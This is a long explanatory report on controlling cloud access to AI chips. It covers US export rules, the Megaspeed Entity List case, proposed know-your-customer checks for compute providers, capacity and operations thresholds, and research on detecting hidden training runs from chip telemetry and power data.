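# Controlling who may rent AI computing power: customer checks, usage limits and licences for cloud access

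## Why a chip's location matters less when its computing power is rented

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of chips to carry out calculations. The term also means the amount of calculation they have done. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train a model by running large amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips, and they also need chips to answer the model's users. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of these chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China to slow its technological progress, especially in military uses.

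Export controls of this kind apply to goods, but few AI developers own the chips they use. Most rent them from a compute provider, a firm that gives others access to computing power. This service is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer rents servers, chips and storage over a network and chooses what to run on them. A company barred from buying a chip can therefore rent one located in another country. Researchers in compute governance, the study of how governments can steer AI through computing power, have proposed controlling such access based on who the customer is and how much computing power it uses. Many of them work at or with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

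### How a firm trains a model on chips abroad

Suppose a company in Shanghai rents four thousand chips from a provider in Malaysia for three months to train a language model. The provider reserves the machines and gives the company's engineers login details. The engineers upload their code and training data, start the job and monitor it from their desks. Over the next weeks, the chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. When the run ends, the engineers download the parameters as a file. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit line can carry in under half an hour. The company can then run the model in Shanghai, or keep renting in Malaysia and serve its users from there, and no hardware has passed through customs.

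A cloud provider keeps the chips it rents out. It knows how many hours each customer uses, since it bills for them, and it can cut off a customer's access. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) contrasted this control with the export of chips, where the seller cannot recall a chip or control its use and the buyer can combine it with others into a large cluster. They therefore advised against a blanket ban on Chinese use of the cloud. They thought that under a ban US providers would lose market share while China built up its own capacity or found access elsewhere.

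A weakness in Egan and Heim's argument is that the power to cut off access helps only if someone uses it in time. A provider can stop a training run halfway, but it cannot take back a model that the customer has already downloaded. Egan and Heim acknowledged that in 2023 there was no formal mechanism for overseeing Chinese use of controlled chips through the cloud.

### What makes compute governable

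*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general theory behind such proposals. Its nineteen authors come from OpenAI, GovAI, several universities and other institutions. The paper argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, the other two things AI development needs, and gives four reasons.

Compute is detectable because training the largest models takes buildings that are hard to hide. An Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Finally, few companies supply the chips. The Taiwanese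 company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market in designing graphics processors for data centres.

A trained model has few of these properties. Sastry and colleagues rate it low on detectability and quantifiability. They argue that rules on the use of finished models will not be enough, because a model can run on modest hardware and copies are easy to transfer. The best time for control is therefore before the company in Shanghai has the model file.

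Governments could use compute to increase their visibility into AI development, change the allocation of computing power, and enforce rules. Visibility means knowing who develops and deploys advanced AI. A chip registry and reports from cloud providers on their heaviest users would both improve it. Allocation means changing who gets compute, for instance by subsidising academic researchers or denying chips to a rival state. Enforcement means preventing or responding to rule violations, for which a government could withdraw compute from the offender or, more speculatively, have limits built into chips.

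A regulator who knows where every large cluster is and who owns it still knows little about how it is used, Sastry and colleagues observe, because most AI developers reach their chips over a network and customers lease capacity across borders. They discuss requiring providers to check customers' identities and report large uses, an idea the Commerce Department had included in a proposed rule in January 2024. Rental also makes enforcement easier, because a provider can cap a customer's total use, require an audit of the model before allowing a large job, and withdraw access when it detects a possible breach. Sastry and colleagues would not leave these decisions to the provider, since a firm that earns money on every hour it sells has a reason to allow too many. They also list cloud access, along with smuggling and the use of uncontrolled chips, among the ways firms were already getting around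 the US controls.

The paper's premise that cloud supply is concentrated has held up less well. It rested on the dominance of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the market outside China. Megaspeed, the provider at the centre of the dispute in 2026, is a much newer kind of business, a specialist that rents out AI chips in South-East Asia. A control that relies on three large, cautious companies does not automatically cover it.

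The nineteen authors also acknowledge limits to their case. Algorithms improve, so a given level of ability takes less compute every year. A specialised model, in biology for example, may be dangerous with a small fraction of the compute a general one uses. Better methods of splitting a training run across several sites would make large runs harder to spot. Reports on customers can expose trade secrets and private information, and a threshold that covers only the largest companies today may later cover much of the industry. The authors also differed considerably over which, if any, of the measures they described would be desirable.

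### The gap in US export law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, came to treat buying chips very differently from renting their computing power.

Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A licence is also required if the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, is headquartered there. The requirement therefore covers purchases by subsidiaries that operate in other countries, as the legal commentary *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) stresses.

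For about a year, it was unclear whether an older licence requirement still applied. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, trace the confusion to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in which BIS introduced a worldwide licence requirement for certain chips and moved the older requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS (2026) answered on 31 May 2026 that it did, and that exporters should continue to seek licences for the customers it covers. Meanwhile, "bona fide" data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had, though BIS did not define "bona fide".

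BIS had taken the opposite position on rentals years earlier. In October 2008 an inquirer asked whether providers of cloud computing fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export rules. BIS (2009) replied on 13 January that the service itself does not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore need not ask about a customer's nationality. BIS's reasoning also meant that when a customer based abroad sends the results of a computation out of the United States, those results normally have no exporter. The provider is not normally the exporter because the benefit goes to the customer, and the customer cannot be the exporter because the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States.

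A provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted being aware that this was highly probable as knowledge. A provider that sent the customer non-public software or manuals might also be exporting them. An older licence exception barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using certain exported computers remotely. But BIS decided that this bar could not apply to a cloud that sends jobs to whichever machines are free, where nobody can tell which machine a given user has reached.

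BIS (2014) reaffirmed its position when asked about online shops whose customers use software without downloading it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Under US export controls, a supplier needed a licence to sell even one advanced chip to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, but the same subsidiary could rent ten thousand such chips from a nearby independent data centre without anyone needing a licence. BIS narrowed this gap with a rule issued on 16 November 2026. Before then, the Entity List, the US list of named foreign organisations to which controlled goods may not go without a licence, provided some deterrent. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips* records that BIS could add foreign firms that trained models for Chinese companies to the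 list if the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even where no export violation had occurred.

### Chinese firms' rentals abroad

Renting was generally legal, so it appears in few official records. The public evidence consists of some government statements and a larger number of press reports, several of which rely on unnamed sources.

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-documented case. It used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* (2026). US officials opened an investigation in 2024 and have confirmed some details of it. In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said investigators had asked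 Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list the following month. US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

On 23 November BIS filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will presume against granting it. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed has denied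 illegally diverting chips to China. BIS also did not give the renting of capacity to Chinese customers as its reason.

One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and press reports about it go further than officials have. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre of the company YTL in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Reuters found in Singapore business filings that Apex had provided financing to Speedmatrix, according to its story *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026). The evidence on the sums involved is weak. *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (Radar Digital, 2026) mentions billion-dollar prepayments linked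 to rentals of AI computing. The filings are the strongest evidence here, but financing a data-centre company is compatible with an ordinary lease of its capacity. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", promised to contest it and denied any diversion.

US officials had begun looking at rentals some months earlier. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of accessing such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department, and it did not come from an investigation. A few days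 later the enforcement arm of BIS began a review, according to a Bloomberg report of 7 August described in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its staff were compiling one list of countries whose black markets move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because such remote use was legal.

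In November Chinese companies hurried to secure computing capacity while they could. Reuters reported on the 12th, citing three people familiar with the matter, that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to reserve Nvidia chips overseas, and that other companies had approached data-centre operators about doing so. Smaller AI developers were considering the same in South-East Asia. The companies feared that a scandal linking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Alice Huang would speed the Senate's passage of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to such chips. Reuters' sources would not identify the cloud provider. The story is good evidence that companies were worried, but it gives no quantities and so gives little indication of how much computing power anyone actually rented.

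### Where location still counts

Chips installed in Johor can later be moved elsewhere. In March 2026 US prosecutors brought conspiracy charges against three people, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer. They accused them of using a company in South-East Asia to pass servers with Nvidia chips on to China. Prosecutors said the company bought about US$2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went to China. As of the AsiaOne report, no court had convicted the defendants. Once such servers are in China, foreign providers can't disconnect their users and foreign inspectors can't count the machines. Anyone who wants to limit Chinese access to compute therefore has to check both whether the chips are still in their racks and who is logged in, since finding the chips in place doesn't show who is using them.

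Location also determines which government can send inspectors. The United States can give orders to a US cloud company about its data centres abroad, but it has no general right to enter a building in Singapore or Malaysia, and its officials visited Megaspeed together with Singaporean officials. The host state's cooperation may also be limited. After the blacklisting, Tan reports, Malaysia's investment authority said it would notify every data-centre operator in the country and advise them not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. This was only advice, though the trade ministry added that it would act against anyone who had broken the law. BIS had listed three of the companies under Malaysia, but the ministry said that, according to Malaysian records, one of them, PT Megaspeed International, was neither a Malaysian entity nor an operator or tenant of any data centre there.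 It is Megaspeed's subsidiary in Indonesia.

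## Identifying the customer and its owners

A provider has to know who a customer is before it can refuse or report them. Cloud companies have usually asked for little information. In 2021, commenters told the Commerce Department that US providers collected no uniform set of details before opening an account, though most wanted an email address and a means of payment. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed on 29 January 2024, reports these comments and would have required much more.

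Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, require a business to establish who a customer is and who owns it before serving it. A compute provider following such rules collects the customer's details, verifies them and traces the people who own the company. It then keeps a record, reports certain customers to the government, and checks again from time to time.

### What banking teaches

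The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks to identify their customers and each corporate customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Banks must also check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. When Egan and Heim proposed a similar scheme for compute providers in October 2023, they drew some warnings from the banks' experience. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 sharply increased reporting, but it also made customers more evasive. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money across days and accounts, a practice known as structuring. The system is also expensive, with US financial institutions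 spending an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022.

Cloud providers' customer checks most resemble those of banks when an account is opened. Afterwards, a bank can see where the money goes, but a cloud provider does not normally look at its customer's code or data.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim hoped to avoid most of the costs that banks face by checking very few customers. They suggested a full check only for customers using more compute than a threshold, set at about the amount used to train the largest models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Customers who spend that much usually negotiate with a sales team, and the provider already has a reason to find out whether they can pay. They also have their company papers ready because their banks require them. Egan and Heim thought that covering every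 AI model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They accepted that their scheme would miss small specialised models, including some that could help in developing biochemical weapons. For ordinary cloud customers, they suggested a lighter check.

Under the full check, a company would supply proof of incorporation, its registered address, its articles of association, a tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and beneficial owners, the provider would also need dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The provider would check these details against domestic and foreign official registers, ask what the computing power was for and, where relevant, investigate anyone the customer sublet it to. It would keep records of both sales and refusals.

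The provider would then compare the customer with "high-risk" profiles drawn up by the government and report any match. A profile might include being on the Entity List, having funding of unclear origin, or requesting far more compute than leading models require. It might also include strong links to a country of concern, such as an owner who lives there, a director affiliated with one of its research institutions, or large flows of data to it. Some of these signs would fit many legitimate firms, so they are better grounds for a report than for a refusal. Refusals would rest on separate rules. Egan and Heim wanted BIS to require a licence before a provider could sell above-threshold compute to a company on the Entity List.

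A new unit in the Commerce Department would design the scheme with industry and revise it regularly. The unit could order a provider to suspend a customer. Egan and Heim wanted regulators to be willing to impose large fines from the start, to avoid repeating the Bank Secrecy Act's first decade.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

Three months later the Commerce Department proposed a much broader check, based on two executive orders and designed largely for a different problem, foreign hackers' use of US servers. Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 to stop hackers from renting servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators caught up. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added reports on the training of large AI models and identity checks by foreign resellers. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as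 a service* (2024) notes that the department placed the proposal outside the Export Administration Regulations. The proposal would not have made being Chinese a reason in itself to refuse a customer.

The duties would have applied to every US person that sold IaaS, including US resellers. They would have covered free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers. Customers of any size would have gone through the same identity check, from a student in Jakarta renting one small server to a company renting four thousand AI chips. The duties would have reached foreign resellers indirectly, because US providers could have supplied only those that ran an equivalent check. BIS left out the foreign subsidiaries of US providers after commenters argued in 2021 that including them would exceed the president's order.

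A provider would first have established whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, it would have had nothing more to do. It would have needed a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the places where the customer would use the service. It would also have logged the IP addresses used to reach the account and the time of each visit. BIS left out national identity numbers, which it considered too burdensome to verify.

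Each provider could verify customers through documents, other methods or both, so long as it reached a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. It also needed a plan for customers it could not verify, setting out when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted use while checks continued, and when to close the account.

A beneficial owner was any individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25 per cent of it. Five partners who each held 20 per cent would all fall below the ownership threshold, so only the vaguer test of control could identify any of them as beneficial owners. The definition also fits poorly with the chip export rules, which depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The proposed list of details had no entry for a parent company. A Singapore subsidiary could have completed it truthfully without naming its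 parent in Beijing, although the home address of whoever controlled the subsidiary might have revealed the connection.

Providers would have kept these records for two years after an account was closed or last used. They would have sent the department an annual certificate describing their methods, listing their foreign resellers and giving the number of accounts they had failed to verify. Customers' names would mostly have stayed with the provider until investigators asked for them. Customers would have had to report new beneficial owners, and providers would have rechecked customers' information periodically.

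BIS expected a manager to spend about twenty minutes checking each new account. That is enough time to look up a company in a register, but hardly enough to trace a chain of shell companies through several countries. BIS estimated that running the checks would cost the whole industry between $78,000 and $71.5 million a year. The range was wide because it did not know how many firms resell cloud services. The lower figure assumed 25 affected firms and the upper one 1,837, including every US telecommunications reseller.

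### Training reports, special measures and exemptions

Only the AI provisions would have routinely sent customers' identities to the government. A provider would have had 15 days to report any transaction that it knew could let a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" had the same broad meaning as in the export rules. The report would have named the customer and its owners and given the estimated number of calculations, the planned dates, and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. BIS left the technical definition of such a model, including any compute threshold, to later rules. A US cloud company would also have had to report buying a stake in a foreign developer if it paid partly in computing credits and had reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model.

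The Secretary of Commerce could also have imposed "special measures" banning accounts or setting conditions on them. One kind would have applied to customers in a country where a significant number of people used US cloud services for malicious cyber activity or sold them to people who did. The other would have applied to particular foreign persons who had done either. A measure would have lapsed after a year unless renewed, and providers would have had at least 180 days to comply. Because the power covered only malicious cyber activity, the Secretary could not have used it against a Chinese developer merely for training a powerful model.

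A provider could have been exempted from the identity checks by running an approved programme to deter abuse. It would have had to define, watch for and respond to warning signs, such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity. In deciding on an exemption, the department would have considered whether the provider cooperated with police and shared threat analysis with other firms. An exempt provider would still have had to report AI training.

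### The objections

Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* that the department received nearly 500 comments. The software trade group BSA wanted a narrower scope and lower costs, and Amazon Web Services pointed to security problems.

Many in the industry doubted that the checks would stop the people they were aimed at. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, and ten other groups wrote that malicious actors were unlikely to give their real details. They cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded that identity verification was unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. They also expected foreign customers, particularly in the European Union, to suspect US providers of collecting personal data for the police. They preferred the exemption for firms with programmes to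 deter abuse. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology took a similar position but wanted the department to define what a programme must contain, allow time to set one up, and give firms due process before revoking an exemption.

This objection is strong against the rule as drafted but weaker against Egan and Heim's scheme. A hacker needs only a few servers for a few days and can rent them with a stolen identity. A company that wants thousands of chips for three months has to negotiate a contract and pay tens of millions of dollars, which is much harder to do under a false name. BIS had heard in 2021 that capable attackers would evade identity checks, and it recorded the point in the proposal without answering it directly.

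CCIA and its co-signatories asked how the rule's requirement for training reports would interact with the Stored Communications Act, which bars providers from disclosing customer records without legal process. They also said that providers do not readily know how their customers train or protect their models. They asked the department to handle these reports in a separate rule and to consider limiting them to countries of concern.

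Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but wanted to postpone the training reports. They said the proposal did not explain why the government should monitor the training of models more closely than their use. Criminals had already used Llama 2, an open model that anyone can download, and had no need to train their own. They thought the proposal's definition might cover most recent language models, since most can write code. They also feared that foreign developers would move to providers outside the United States to hide their plans from the US government, so they advised waiting until allies had adopted matching rules.

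### What became of the rule

There is no sign that BIS had issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal by December 2026. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an automated index entry, lists no final rule for the proposal, though that is weak evidence by itself. Agencies normally answer public comments when they issue a final rule, and BIS appears not to have answered the 2024 comments.

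On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the legal basis for the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. Trump's 2021 order, the legal basis for the identity checks, seems to have survived, since a 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register lists both orders and marks only Biden's as revoked. The department could probably still finish the general identity check, but it would need other authority for the training reports, the part most relevant to AI.

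A separate rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5.

### KYC as a condition of selling chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already brought customer checks into export law in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on chip sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 to users in China and Macau. To qualify, the exporter must meet several conditions on who will use the chips remotely.

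The exporter must obtain a description of the recipient's KYC procedures and give it to BIS. These procedures must keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List. The exporter must also list any intended remote IaaS users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the recipient will get BIS's agreement before transferring models trained on them to users not named in the licence application.

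The 2026 BIS policy is better suited to chip controls than the 2024 proposal, because BIS learns the intended users' names before the chips leave and the test extends to the ultimate parent. But it leaves the checking to a less reliable party. A data centre in China checks its own customers and a US exporter vouches for its procedures, whereas the 2024 proposal would have had a US company check customers using machines that it could switch off. BIS reserves the right to confirm the exporter's statements by any method it chooses, but its officials cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without China's consent. The list covers intended users at the time of the application, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it.

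### Where identification fails

A provider that sells capacity to a reseller may know nothing about the reseller's customers. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to check their customers' identities. A US provider would have had to give the department a foreign reseller's written procedures within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not corrected its failings. That would have given resellers a reason to comply, but a provider cannot tell from a reseller's procedures whether the names in the reseller's files are real. For large orders, Egan and Heim's suggestion that the provider investigate the sublessees itself is more convincing, because there are few of them.

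Shell companies are harder to deal with. Egan and Heim hoped that a rule due to take effect in January 2024 would help by requiring companies registered in the United States to tell FinCEN who controls them. FinCEN narrowed the rule in March 2025 and has since made the change final, so it now helps less than they expected. They also proposed that government investigators make spot checks on large customers, which remains practical while there are few of them. A buyer could instead divide an order among several companies and providers, much as bank customers split their deposits. To catch this, providers would have to compare customer lists, and Egan and Heim wanted official guidance on whether antitrust law allows it. They mentioned private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the names on both lists without revealing the rest.

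The largest gap is providers outside US law. The 2024 proposal covered services that a US person owned or that ran on US territory. Even if finalised, it would not have covered Megaspeed, and a customer who disliked the identity questions could have gone to a provider outside US law. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted the United States to agree common identity requirements with its allies. Egan and Heim proposed an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. The task force publishes a list of countries that fail to meet its standards. Egan and Heim preferred persuasion but noted that the United States could ultimately withhold chips from countries and companies that refused. That threat is less effective against a provider that already has all the chips it needs.

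## Measuring how much a customer uses, and for what

Most proposals for controlling rented compute exempt small customers, partly to save the cost of checking them and partly because someone adapting a model on eight chips gives a regulator little reason for concern. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because AI systems differ by orders of magnitude in the compute they need. Most customers would either stay far below a high threshold or pass it with their first order.

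A threshold can apply to the total number of operations (single additions or multiplications) that a customer uses to train a model, which is a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be. It can also apply to capacity, the number of operations per second that the customer's chips could perform. Capacity shows only how much computing the customer could do, but a provider knows it as soon as the two sides sign a contract.

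### Total operations

Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. The threshold was high enough to exclude the models that existed then but low enough to cover the next generation.

A provider may not know at the outset which customers will reach the threshold, because usage adds up as the chips run. Egan and Heim proposed that providers convert the chip-hours they bill for into operations and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity check would lose access. The count overstates the compute used to train any one model, because developers also run trials. Egan and Heim thought a whole project might use two to four times as much compute as the final training run.

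### Chip capacity

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access measures capacity, using the US regulatory metric of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies when a data centre provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to the companies the rule covers.

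An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. A legal alert from the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, indirectly supports this figure by equating 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips. At roughly 15,800 TPP per chip, the line falls at about 760 H100s.

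An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing chips among connected buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls that run one job together clearly count as linked, but it is less clear whether two distant sites that only exchange backups do. It is also unclear whether ten Chinese customers with a hundred H100s each would count as one thousand chips. The preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in others to compute for "companies".

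### A customer with 2,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s in one data centre for 90 days and achieves 40 per cent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

2,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations.

The company has 2.6 times the capacity that triggers the November 2026 rule, but performs about a sixteenth of the operations in Biden's threshold. The table compares it with three other customers, all at 40 per cent of peak speed.

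| Rental of H100s | Capacity (TPP) | Operations | Over 12,000,000 TPP? | Over 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for one day | 15.8 million | 3 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| 500 for two years | 7.9 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | No |
| 2,000 for 90 days | 31.6 million | 6 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 40,000 for 90 days | 632 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The capacity line covers large clusters whether the customer trains a model, answers users' questions or leaves the chips idle. It does not account for how long the customer uses the chips, so it covers a customer who needs a thousand chips for a day but misses one who keeps 500 busy for two years. The customer it misses performs twice as many operations as the company with 2,000 chips. The operations threshold covers only the very largest training runs. A customer just under the capacity line would need more than ten years to reach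 the operations threshold.

Estimates of the chips needed for 10^26 operations vary with the assumptions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent of peak speed. At 16-bit precision, however, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 would be enough. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so switching to them would double the operations in the example but leave the TPP unchanged, since the shorter bit length cancels out the higher speed.

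### What a provider can learn

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers. As securers, providers protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they log who used how much compute. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and activities, and as enforcers, they limit or withdraw access. Providers already do much of this for commercial reasons, but Heim and colleagues doubt that providers' security would stop hackers working for a government.

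Verification is the least developed role. The most reliable evidence comes from billing, which records the type and number of chips a customer reserved and for how long. Customers can hardly falsify these records, because the provider allocates the machines. Multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the hours reserved and an assumed utilisation rate gives an estimate of the customer's total operations. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The customer's total is an upper limit on the size of any single job, even when the provider doesn't know what the customer is doing.

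Providers also collect technical data, such as power draw and traffic between machines, to keep their machines running. Some record how busy each chip's processors and memory are. These data help providers work out what kind of job is running, which is called workload classification. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, exchanging data in regular patterns with little traffic to the internet. During inference, when a finished model is run to answer users, chip activity depends on when requests arrive. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers to declare what they are doing, compare the declaration with the data, and investigate any conflicts.

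When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best classifiers reached about 95 per cent accuracy, mostly on jobs that researchers had run themselves. They warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Tests of workload classification

Newer tests have reached higher accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) covers 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, in machines with up to eight chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video processing or cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs. Once a second they took nine readings that the chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and they trained a classifier on these readings. It distinguished training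 from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the non-training samples as training.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on kinds of disguise it had not been trained on. It detected at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training runs that used several chips. Its detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest cases, in which the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a single chip. The multi-chip result matters more because nobody trains a leading model on one chip, but eight chips are far fewer than the thousands in a commercial cluster.

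When training is rare, a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent can mean that most flagged jobs are ordinary ones. A provider that checked a thousand ordinary jobs and ten training runs would flag about thirty ordinary jobs along with the ten training runs. The provider could reduce false alarms by watching each job for longer, setting a stricter cut-off and checking only customers above a capacity threshold.

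The readings also have to be genuine. A provider can usually stop a customer from tampering with them, but a data-centre operator that wanted to hide its customers' training could send a regulator false ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore apply to a dishonest operator only if the chips have tamper-resistant hardware for taking and transmitting the readings.

A regulator could instead install its own meter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Using 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They made another 680 recordings of disguised training. A classifier trained on other disguises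 caught at least 99 per cent of three new kinds but only 48 to 88 per cent of a fourth. An additional rule raised that last figure to 98 per cent or more. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested only one chip, and fitting such probes to thousands would be laborious.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied using a power meter for the whole facility to detect training. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs. In small-scale experiments,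 that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. The power data came from a simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm would cause false alarms. The approach would suit a foreign data centre whose operator the regulator does not trust, but it needs a trial in a real data centre.

### What requires the customer's code and data

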